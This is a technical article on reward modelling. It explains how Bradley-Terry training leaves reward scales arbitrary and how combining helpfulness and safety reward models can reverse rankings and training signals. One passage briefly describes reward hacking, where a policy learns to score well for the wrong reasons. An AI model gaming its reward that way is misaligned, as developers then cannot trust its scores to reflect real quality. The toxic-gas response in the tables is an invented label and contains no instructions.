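# Scale dependence and rank reversal when combining separately trained reward models

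## Reward models and why several are combined

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score for how good it is on some objective. Developers of large language models train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The scores then substitute for human judgement on far more responses than annotators could read. Many developers use several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then need to combine the scores, and the rule they choose can determine which response ranks highest.

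### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that preceded ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

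A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which an annotator has marked the better one. The model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. During training, the network scores both responses in a pair, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Because annotators only choose between responses and never assign scores, the training data don't define what a score of 3 means.

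The annotator can also be a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another of the company's models. That model compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled to cancel any bias towards the one shown first. The developers averaged the four results and kept only pairs with a clear gap. For the safety reward model, they collected 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" and trained on single responses instead of pairs. The two reward models' scores therefore came from different kinds of label and different training objectives.

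### Picking a response, then training a policy

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the language model alone. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses to the same prompt, scores them and returns the highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Here x is the prompt, the $y_i$ are the sampled responses, which form the candidate set, and r is the reward model. Rejection sampling is similar, but the developer then fine-tunes the language model on the selected responses; Lambert puts the usual number of samples at 10 to 30 or more per prompt. With a single reward model, best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten or adding five to each doesn't change which response is selected.

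Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model, which researchers in this setting call the policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the usual objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally the model as it stood when this stage began. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only a proxy. A policy trained only to maximize the score tends to produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons,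 a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek's developers saw this with their preference-based rewards, so they used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

To improve the objective, the training algorithm needs some idea of whether a given response did better or worse than expected. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional copy of the language model to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does without that copy and scores each response against the others drawn for the same prompt. The policy samples a group of G responses, the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm computes for each one an advantage:

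$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training pushes the policy to make a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 responses.

A response's advantage is relative to the other responses in its group. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3, so the response scoring 3 has an advantage of zero, and training does not favour it. If the policy had drawn a response scoring 2 instead of the 6, the mean would be 2, the standard deviation about 0.71, and the advantage of the response scoring 3 about 1.41. With one reward model, the order within the group stays the same, because the formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. But the strength of the training signal, and sometimes its sign, depends on which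 other responses were sampled. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that GRPO learns only from these within-group differences. If all the responses in a group score the same, the prompt contributes no preference among them.

### Why developers keep objectives apart

Helpfulness and safety conflict on some prompts. If a developer trains one reward model on annotators' overall preferences, the labels don't show how each annotator settled that conflict. The developer then can't tell from the training data at what rate the model trades one against the other, and can't change that rate without collecting new labels. Separate reward models, such as the two that Meta trained for Llama 2 in 2023, at least make the trade-off explicit.

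The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence that refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones are competing objectives. Beam's developers trained a specialist version of their model for alignment and safety, then merged it with other specialists by distillation, in which the final model learns to imitate its teachers. During the specialist's reinforcement learning, its refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. The developers used a single judge for both kinds of task, so these figures are not evidence that a particular way of combining two reward models went wrong. They do suggest that training specialists separately postpones the trade-off more than it removes it.

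The conflict between helpfulness and safety seems to vary in strength. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work in which further training for helpfulness degraded safety, in some cases even when the training data was harmless. In the paper's own experiments on agents, however, the gains from safety training persisted through later helpfulness training. A developer who tracked only an overall score could not tell whether safety had degraded or persisted.

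Separate reward models are also practical because different objectives need different labels and sometimes apply to different parts of the text. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scores only the final summary shown to the user, whereas its safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning before the summary, since harmful content could appear in either. Other objectives don't need a learned model. DeepSeek also rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language because the model had been mixing languages in its reasoning. This last reward slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests, but the developers decided by hand to accept that loss for better readability.

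A developer who collects several scores must still reduce them to one ordering, because best-of-n returns a single response and the training objective above takes a single r(x, y). Current methods do this in quite different ways. DeepSeek's developers assigned each general query to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and scored it with only the matching reward model. They added the remaining rewards together. Using only one of the two models per query avoids comparing a safety score with a helpfulness score, but when both qualities matter for a query, one of them goes unscored.

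*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training a policy on the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. On prompts about language learning, the policy trained with one algorithm scored 0.990 for safety, 3.990 for helpfulness and 3.650 combined. The policy trained with another algorithm scored 0.825 for safety, 4.706 for helpfulness and 3.884 combined, so the combined score ranks the less safe policy higher. That ranking may be right for language learning, where little can go wrong, but the same scores would produce the same ranking on prompts where unsafe answers could do serious harm.

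Other methods rescale the rewards before adding them. With several rewards, ordinary GRPO sums them and then normalises the total within the group. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward within the group before summing, to preserve distinctions between different combinations of rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) says this reduces the mismatch between reward scales, but objects that it is still a form of implicit weighting. The objection is fair, because dividing each reward by its own spread in the group also determines how much that reward counts.

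### Responses as rows, objectives as columns

Choosing between options that do well on different measures is a much older problem than reward modelling. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis study it, mostly to help people decide about things like road routes or public investments. Their basic tool is a table with a row for each option, called an alternative, and a column for each measure, called a criterion. The British government's 2009 manual *Multi-criteria analysis* introduces the table with seven toasters, compared on price, evenness of toasting and four other features.

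The same layout works for a candidate set. Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a policy produces four responses. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: names the dangerous combinations and explains the risk | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B: the same, plus how to produce as much toxic gas as possible | 4.5 | −1.0 |
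| C: refuses to answer | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| D: gives a vague general warning | 1.5 | 1.5 |

One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Response A dominates D, so we can rule out D without deciding how much safety should count. Dominance is attractive for reward models because it depends only on the order of the scores within each column. However, it rarely identifies a single best response. In any pair drawn from A, B and C, each response scores higher on one criterion and lower on the other.

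Most methods use weights, numbers that set how much each criterion counts. The usual rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results. With a weight of 1 on both criteria, A gets 5.0, B gets 3.5, D gets 3.0 and C gets 2.0. If helpfulness counts more than twice as much as safety, B overtakes A. The weighted sum is a compensatory rule, so a high enough score on one criterion makes up for any low score on another. Here, B's extra helpfulness makes up for its instructions on making gas. According to the manual, such trade-offs are acceptable for most public decisions but may be unacceptable where ethical issues are central. The manual also says that non-compensatory methods often fail to separate the options in real applications.

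In decision analysis, a criterion's weight expresses the value of moving from the bottom of its scale to the top, so the weight has no meaning until someone has fixed both ends. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns against setting weights by perceived importance alone. In its example, people give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the worst and best options barely differ in safety. Decision analysts can correct this by asking people about the actual range, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no agreed top or bottom to ask about.

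Decision analysts have also long worried about rank reversal, in which the order of two alternatives changes because of something that should not affect it. The manual describes the best-known case, in which adding a new option swaps the places of two unrelated ones. Many analysts regard this as a sign that the method is unsound. They developed the idea for human decisions, not language models, so whether a given reversal can occur among reward models depends on the rule in use and needs checking case by case.

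The winner in the table depends on the scale of the helpfulness scores. If training had produced a helpfulness model with the same rankings but scores three times as large, and both weights stayed at 1, B would total 12.5 and A 11.0, so the response with the gas instructions would win. If a developer rescales each column by the spread of its scores across the candidate set, as in *GDPO*, the refusal in row C affects how much a point of helpfulness counts when comparing A with B. Anyone combining reward models therefore needs to know when the winner depends on an arbitrary scale and when it depends on which other responses were present.

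## What fixes the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward model

The safety model in the cleaning-products example could have produced scores five points higher, or three times as large, and still ranked the four responses in the same order. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, but it does set their scale, based on how consistently annotators agree. The length of training, the loss function and the network's internal workings can also change the scale.

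### Scores without a zero

For a prompt x and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the annotators' recorded choices are as probable as possible. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, a paper on reward models for role-playing chatbots, give the standard loss to minimise, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

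$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough comparisons a neural network trained with this loss approaches the true reward, but only up to an additive constant. They also argue for letting annotators compare responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the differences between the prompts' constants and leave one free constant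 for the whole model, but most preference datasets don't include them. Because one network scores every prompt, the constants will be somewhat related, but the preference labels don't determine them.

The score of −1.0 for response B in the cleaning-products table therefore means only that B ranks below the other three responses, not that it is unsafe. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025), NVIDIA's comparison of reward models, reports results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The paper's best Bradley-Terry model produced scores between −33.50 and 2.654, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better one as the worse one. A rule such as "discard anything with a safety score below zero" has no basis in Bradley-Terry training unless the developer first sets a zero point, for instance by measuring every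 score relative to that of a reference response.

### A scale in units of agreement

Multiplying the scores does change the likelihood. If a share p of annotators prefers one response to another, the gap that best fits their choices is the log-odds of p:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 90% of the labels for a pair agree, the gap between the two responses' scores is ln 9, or about 2.20. If 60% agree, the gap is about 0.41. Doubling every score would make the model predict 98.8% agreement on the first pair, which fits the labels worse. A particular scale therefore fits the labels best.

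However, this scale measures how much annotators agree, not how important the difference is. In the cleaning-products table, A's safety score is 3.0 points above B's, so the model predicts that about 95% of annotators would call A safer. The gap would be just as large if B contained a slightly careless tip that nearly everyone noticed. If B instead contained a serious danger that only a chemist would recognise, annotators might split 60 to 40, and the gap would be 0.41.

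Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind this. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that distribution has spread b, the probability of preferring the first response is $\sigma\big((u_1 - u_2)/b\big)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the true utilities. The probability depends only on the ratio of utility to noise, so annotators who are half as noisy produce scores that are twice as large. The share of correct labels doesn't help to separate utility from noise. In a worked example with normally distributed utilities, Sun and colleagues find that this share depends on the annotators' ability multiplied by the spread of the responses' quality. A developer who sees high agreement in the safety data and low agreement in the helpfulness data can't tell from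 that alone whether the safety annotators were more careful or the safety examples were more clear-cut.

Errors in the labels also change the scale. Suppose a fault flips a fifth of the labels at random in the case with 90% agreement. Of every 100 labels, 72 of the original 90 still favour the first response, and 2 of the other 10 now do too. Recorded agreement falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05, though the responses have not changed. The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives:

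| True agreement | Gap | Agreement after flips | Gap after flips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. Recorded agreement then cannot exceed 80%, so no gap can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. Before the flips, the gap for a pair with 99% agreement is about eleven times the gap for a pair with 60% agreement. Afterwards, the ratio for the same two pairs is less than six, so multiplying all the rewards by one constant cannot restore the original gaps.

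The gaps also depend on the assumed noise distribution. The Thurstone model, an older alternative that Sun and colleagues also discuss, uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. Under it, 90% agreement corresponds to a gap of 1.28 and 60% to a gap of 0.25. Their ratio is 5.1 instead of 5.4, so even the relative size of two gaps depends partly on the choice of model, though only slightly in this range.

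Within one criterion, annotator agreement is still a reasonable guide to how far apart two responses are, because annotators disagree more when the responses are similar in quality. But treating one point of helpfulness as equal to one point of safety assumes that a unit of annotator noise matters equally on both criteria, and neither set of labels contains evidence for that.

### What else changes the scale

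The calculation with 90% agreement assumes many judgements of the same pair, or a network that treats many similar pairs alike. But Sun and colleagues point out that N responses usually come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears in a single pair. A large network may then rank every training pair correctly, and if it does, no finite set of scores fits best. If the chosen response leads by 2 points in every pair, for example, the loss is 0.127. Doubling all the scores cuts it to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the scores grow, so the final scale depends on whatever stops their growth.

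The scale often depends on when training stops. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for only one pass over the data, because more passes led to overfitting and a much higher loss on held-out pairs. They saved a copy of the model every ten steps, tested several of the copies and reported the one with the highest accuracy on RewardBench. They therefore chose the stopping point by accuracy and accepted whatever scale the scores had reached by then.

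Regularisation can limit the growth directly. One common form, label smoothing, trains the model as if a small share α of the labels were wrong. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient of this loss, which is zero when the predicted probability is 1 − α. With the paper's setting of α = 0.1, the best-fitting reward gap is 2.20 even for pairs on which everyone agrees. Setting α = 0.01 would raise that limit to 4.60 with the same labels.

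Margin terms push the other way. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin m from the gap inside the loss, with a larger m for pairs that annotators had judged to be further apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)\big]$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair that annotators marked "much better" (m = 3) and that the model already ranks correctly by 1 point. The ordinary loss is 0.31 and the loss with the margin is 2.13, so training keeps widening the gap. Their own variant instead multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which can also change the scale. For example, a network might be unable to distinguish four similar pairs. If annotators marked one kind of response "much better" in three of them and the other kind "slightly better" in the fourth, multiplying by m changes the ratio of the labels from 3:1 to 9:1. The best-fitting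 gap then rises from 1.10 to 2.20.

ChARM computes the margin m from the reward model itself, as the difference between how well the network predicts the text of the chosen response and how well it predicts the rejected one. This improved preference rankings by 13% over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Fang and colleagues trained one reward model for consistency with a character's background and another for the character's appeal, starting from separate sets of 4,873 and 4,600 expert-labelled pairs. The scale of each model's scores therefore depends partly on how predictable the text was to that network, and nothing in the method makes the two scales match.

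### Internal representations

Growth in the scores has to come from somewhere inside the network. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, locate it by splitting the score into three factors:

$$r(x,y) = \lVert W \rVert \cdot \lVert h(x,y) \rVert \cdot \cos\psi$$

Here h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response just before the network's final layer. W is the list of weights in that layer, and ψ is the angle between h and W. The bars denote length. After training, the length of W was generally still near its starting value of 1. In the two models the researchers tracked, each with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training, and its variance grew too.

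Hong and colleagues mainly studied how well reward models generalize to unfamiliar data. They trained on 51,200 examples with responses from 17 language models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true preferences. In one case, the rank correlation with ArmoRM on new prompts was 0.705 when the responses came from the same 17 models and 0.587 when they came from four new ones. The length of the hidden states also shifted between familiar and unfamiliar data. A scale measured on one set of responses may therefore not hold on another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rescale a reward model only once.

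Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda \Big( \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \big[ r(x_i, y_{i,w}) + r(x_i, y_{i,l}) \big] \Big)^2$$

Hong and colleagues present this penalty as a way to restrain extreme scores. It directly restrains only the shift, not the scale, because a batch with scores of 100 and −100 averages zero and incurs no penalty. However, they measured a much smaller spread in the length of the hidden states, so the penalty seems to limit the scale indirectly. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 pairs, the strongest penalty they tried raised accuracy on the hard comparisons in the RM-Bench benchmark from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed,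 from 70.1% to 70.0%.

Hong and colleagues also tried two losses that address scale more directly. A hinge loss drops to zero once the gap between the two scores reaches a number the developer picks, so that number largely sets the scale. It sometimes beat the ordinary loss on responses from unfamiliar models. A normalised loss divides each gap by the combined size of the two scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the loss unchanged and training sets no scale. It did worse in every scenario. They conclude that the length of the hidden state carries information that a reward model needs.

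Xie and colleagues look at the same distance between hidden states from another angle, as an influence on how much the network learns from each pair. They show that the size of a training update has an upper bound proportional to the product of two quantities:

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{BT} \rVert \;\le\; k \,\big|\sigma(d) - 1\big| \cdot \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert, \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

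When a Bradley-Terry reward model trains on a pair of responses, the size of the update is approximately k times the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' hidden states, where k depends on the network. For the final layer alone, the relation is exact, with k = 1. The prediction error ought to determine how much the network learns, but among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the updates still increased with distance.

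On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. The network represents two programs that differ by one faulty line almost identically. Safety pairs were much further apart, since a refusal and a harmful answer have little text in common. This suggests that a safety model trained on such pairs could reach large scores sooner than a helpfulness model trained on subtle comparisons. Xie and colleagues did not compare the score ranges of separately trained models, so this is an inference from their analysis.

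Their correction, NormBT, weights each pair in inverse proportion to its distance, relative to a running average. They tested it with two small base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs, and accuracy rose in all four combinations. With Google's gemma-2b-it and the more varied dataset, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.25% to 73.57%, and accuracy on reasoning from 75.41% to 80.71%. In a smaller experiment with five random seeds, accuracy on reasoning rose by 5.16 percentage points, while accuracy on safety was essentially unchanged. The running average is needed because typical distances drift during training. Without it, average accuracy fell to 67.78%.

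### Why accuracy says little about scale

All these changes in scale can go unnoticed because the usual tests of reward models depend only on the order of the scores. RewardBench counts how often the better response scores higher, so the scale of the scores affects neither its results nor best-of-n selection.

Sun and colleagues defend this focus on order. They argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that for any two responses the model's scores and the true rewards point in the same direction:

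$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

A model with this property may stretch or squeeze the true reward in any way that keeps the order. Bradley-Terry training is then one option among several, because predicting the exact probability of each preference is harder than the task requires. Sun and colleagues propose to train a classifier on one response at a time to predict whether that response won its comparison, and to use the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, and judged the results by best-of-n selection.

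The argument is sound for selection with a single reward model, but it needs a qualification for reinforcement learning. In the training objective given earlier, multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing the weight β on the KL penalty by k, so a reward model with larger scores lets the policy move further from its starting point. When a developer adds the scores of two reward models, which response wins also depends on the magnitudes of those scores, which order consistency does not constrain.

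### Models trained on a rating scale

Regression reward models avoid much of this uncertainty. Annotators rate each response on a fixed scale, and training minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. Adding 5 to every score or doubling every score would increase the error, so the ratings fix both the zero and the scale.

Wang and colleagues compared this approach with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 and also stated which of the two they preferred and how strongly. The researchers trained both kinds of model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch nearly tied on RewardBench, at 93.0% and 92.7%. The regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and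 4 perfectly helpful. The 36-point range mentioned above came from a later Bradley-Terry model, which started from the regression model and reached 94.1%. Models of similar accuracy can have scales that differ about ninefold.

Ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But a developer can apply an absolute threshold to a regression score, for example by discarding every response below 3. This is partly why Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data.

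The scores of two regression models can't simply be added together because both range from 0 to 4, since a shared range doesn't make the objectives commensurable. On a safety scale, the step from 4 to 3 might mean a missing caveat, while the step from 1 to 0 might mean usable instructions for making poison gas. On a verbosity scale, no step matters nearly as much, and a higher rating isn't necessarily better. The rating scale supplies the fixed top and bottom that decision analysts need before they can set a weight, but someone still has to judge how much moving from the bottom to the top is worth.

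Wang and colleagues faced this problem with a regression model that rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on the same scale. The attributes were far from equal in practice. When annotators explained their preferences in writing, 77.5% of the explanations discussed helpfulness and only 8.0% complexity, according to a language model that classified them. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little room for responses to differ. To combine the five ratings into one score, the researchers searched for the weights that gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, or about four million combinations. Weights chosen this way reflect the benchmark's preferences, which may not match a developer's view of how much safety should count. The weighted combination scored 92.4%, slightly below the 93.0% of the model trained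 on helpfulness alone.

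## How a change of scale changes the combined ranking

The scale of a reward model's scores does not affect best-of-n selection when the model is used alone, but when a developer adds those scores to another model's, their scale acts as a second, unstated weight.

### The effective weight

Suppose a developer combines several reward models with a weighted sum, giving model k the weight $w_k$. Training could have multiplied model k's scores by a positive factor $a_k$ and added a constant $b_k(x)$ for each prompt. The combined score would then be:

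$$\sum_k w_k\big(a_k\, r_k(x,y) + b_k(x)\big) = \sum_k (w_k a_k)\, r_k(x,y) + \text{a constant for prompt } x$$

The constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't change their order. The factor $a_k$ multiplies model k's score, which gives the model an effective weight of $w_k a_k$. Setting every weight to 1 therefore gives the models equal influence only if their scales match.

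Another pair of responses, again with invented scores, shows how a change of scale can reverse the combined ranking. Response A scores 3.0 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety. Response B scores 1.0 and 1.5. With both weights at 1, A wins by 3.5 to 2.5. If training had made the safety scores three times as large, A would score 1.5 on safety and B would score 4.5, so B would win by 5.5 to 4.5. In both cases, the helpfulness model prefers A and the safety model prefers B.

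To find where the order flips, let $d_k$ be A's score minus B's score on model k, and multiply model k's scores by a factor a. A's lead is then:

$$L(a) = \sum_{j \neq k} w_j d_j + a\, w_k d_k, \qquad\text{which is zero at}\qquad a^{*} = -\,\frac{\sum_{j \neq k} w_j d_j}{w_k d_k}$$

In the example, the helpfulness gap is 2.0 and the safety gap is −1.0, so the order flips when the safety score is multiplied by more than 2. The flip point is positive only when model k scores one response higher and the weighted sum of the other models' scores is higher for the other response. With two models, only pairs on which they disagree can flip. If every model scores A higher than B, no positive scales can put B ahead.

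*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this distinction. Its example has three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first program beats the third under any positive weights, but it ranks below the second when test three has more weight than the other two tests combined. The method learns only from comparisons where one response dominates the other, as the first program dominates the third.

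With more candidates, different scales can produce more than two winners. The table below shows the four earlier answers about cleaning products with their safety scores multiplied by different factors and both weights set to 1.

| Factor on safety scores | Careful answer | Gas instructions | Refusal | Vague warning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 3.50 | **4.25** | −0.25 | 1.88 |
| 1 | **5.00** | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
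| 5 | 13.00 | −0.50 | **14.00** | 9.00 |

The gas instructions rank first at any factor below 0.5, and the refusal ranks first at any factor above 4. The vague warning never ranks first, because the careful answer dominates it. An error in scale can make a system dangerous if the factor is too low, or useless if it is too high.

Factors of this size are realistic. The score ranges of NVIDIA's regression and Bradley-Terry models differed about ninefold, so a developer who replaced one with the other and kept the same weights would change the effective weight by about the same factor. The careful answer wins only within an eightfold range of weights, so a change this large would move any weight in that range outside it.

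The same objection applies to adding up different people's reward functions. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling one person's reward function can change the best policy for the group, even though that person's own best policy stays the same. They instead use voting rules, which depend only on each person's ranking of the policies.

### Scale in policy training

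Best-of-n selection uses a combined score only to pick a winner, but reinforcement learning also uses its size. The training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives by setting the derivative for each response's probability to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. For a combined reward R, the best policy is:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

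Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When R is a sum of helpfulness and safety rewards, the exponential splits into one factor for each:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_h r_h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{w_s r_s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Tripling the safety scores has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third of its value for safety alone. The table below applies the formula to responses A and B, assuming they are the only possible responses and the reference model gives them equal probability.

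| Factor on safety scores | A's total | B's total | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 1.9 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 52% | 73% |
| 2.1 | 4.05 | 4.15 | 48% | 27% |
| 3 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 27% | 0.005% |

A modest error in scale shifts the probabilities slightly when the penalty is strong, but it can replace almost every A with a B when the penalty is weak. Group methods such as GRPO can be just as abrupt. If a group contains only A and B, dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages +1 and −1, however small the difference between their totals. Moving the factor from 1.9 to 2.1 then swaps the two advantages, which reverses the training signal without weakening it.

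In policy training, a change of scale also matters when one answer dominates another. It can't reverse the order of their combined scores, but it changes how strongly the policy is pushed toward the dominant answer. The careful answer about cleaning products beats the vague warning by 1.5 points on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety. With β at 1, these gaps multiply the odds of the careful answer by about 7. Tripling the safety scores raises that factor to about 20.

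The problem remains if a developer trains a separate policy for each objective and combines the policies afterwards. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, showed how to do this without retraining, by raising each policy's next-token probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. No reward model is used when the policies are combined, but each policy still depends on the scale of the reward it was trained on. In the running example, with a weight of one half on each policy, the combined policy favours A, but it favours B if the safety policy was trained on tripled scores with the same β.

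Mistakes in scale are also harder to undo after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that with a small enough penalty, the policy concentrates on whichever response is best under the weights used in training. If a different response is best under the correct weights, the policy does worse than a system that chooses among responses at deployment. A developer using best-of-n can correct the weights and rescore the stored samples, but a trained policy may hardly ever produce the response that is best under the corrected weights.

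Small, fixed rewards are particularly vulnerable to changes of scale. A safety check that gives 0 or 1, with a weight of 1, can change the order of two responses only if their other scores differ by less than a point. *RVPO* (2026) warns that raw helpfulness scores or response lengths can outweigh such checks, which makes strict constraints hard to learn. Yamashita and colleagues observed a related failure in a small experiment where a policy assembled programs and 60 checks counted equally. One task had different rules for multiples of 3 and multiples of 11, and 33 was the only input divisible by both. After 153,600 sampled programs, a policy trained on the share of checks passed satisfied 98.07% of them on average. Its probability of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for their own method. Each check had an effective weight of one sixtieth, so passing the last one would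 have raised the reward very little.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test on an image-generation model. The researchers combined a Bradley-Terry reward model, which mostly tracks how attractive an image is, with the share of yes/no questions about the prompt that the image satisfies. Both weights were 1. In one run they added the raw scores, and in another they first divided each reward by its spread within the group. An AI judge preferred the rescaled version overall in 51.3% of comparisons, but the raw sum won 57.2% of the time on faithfulness to the prompt. The faithfulness figure is rough, because the researchers extracted it from the judge's written reasoning and could not classify 30 to 40% of the judgements. Still, it suggests that rescaling shifted influence from faithfulness to attractiveness while the stated weights stayed the same.

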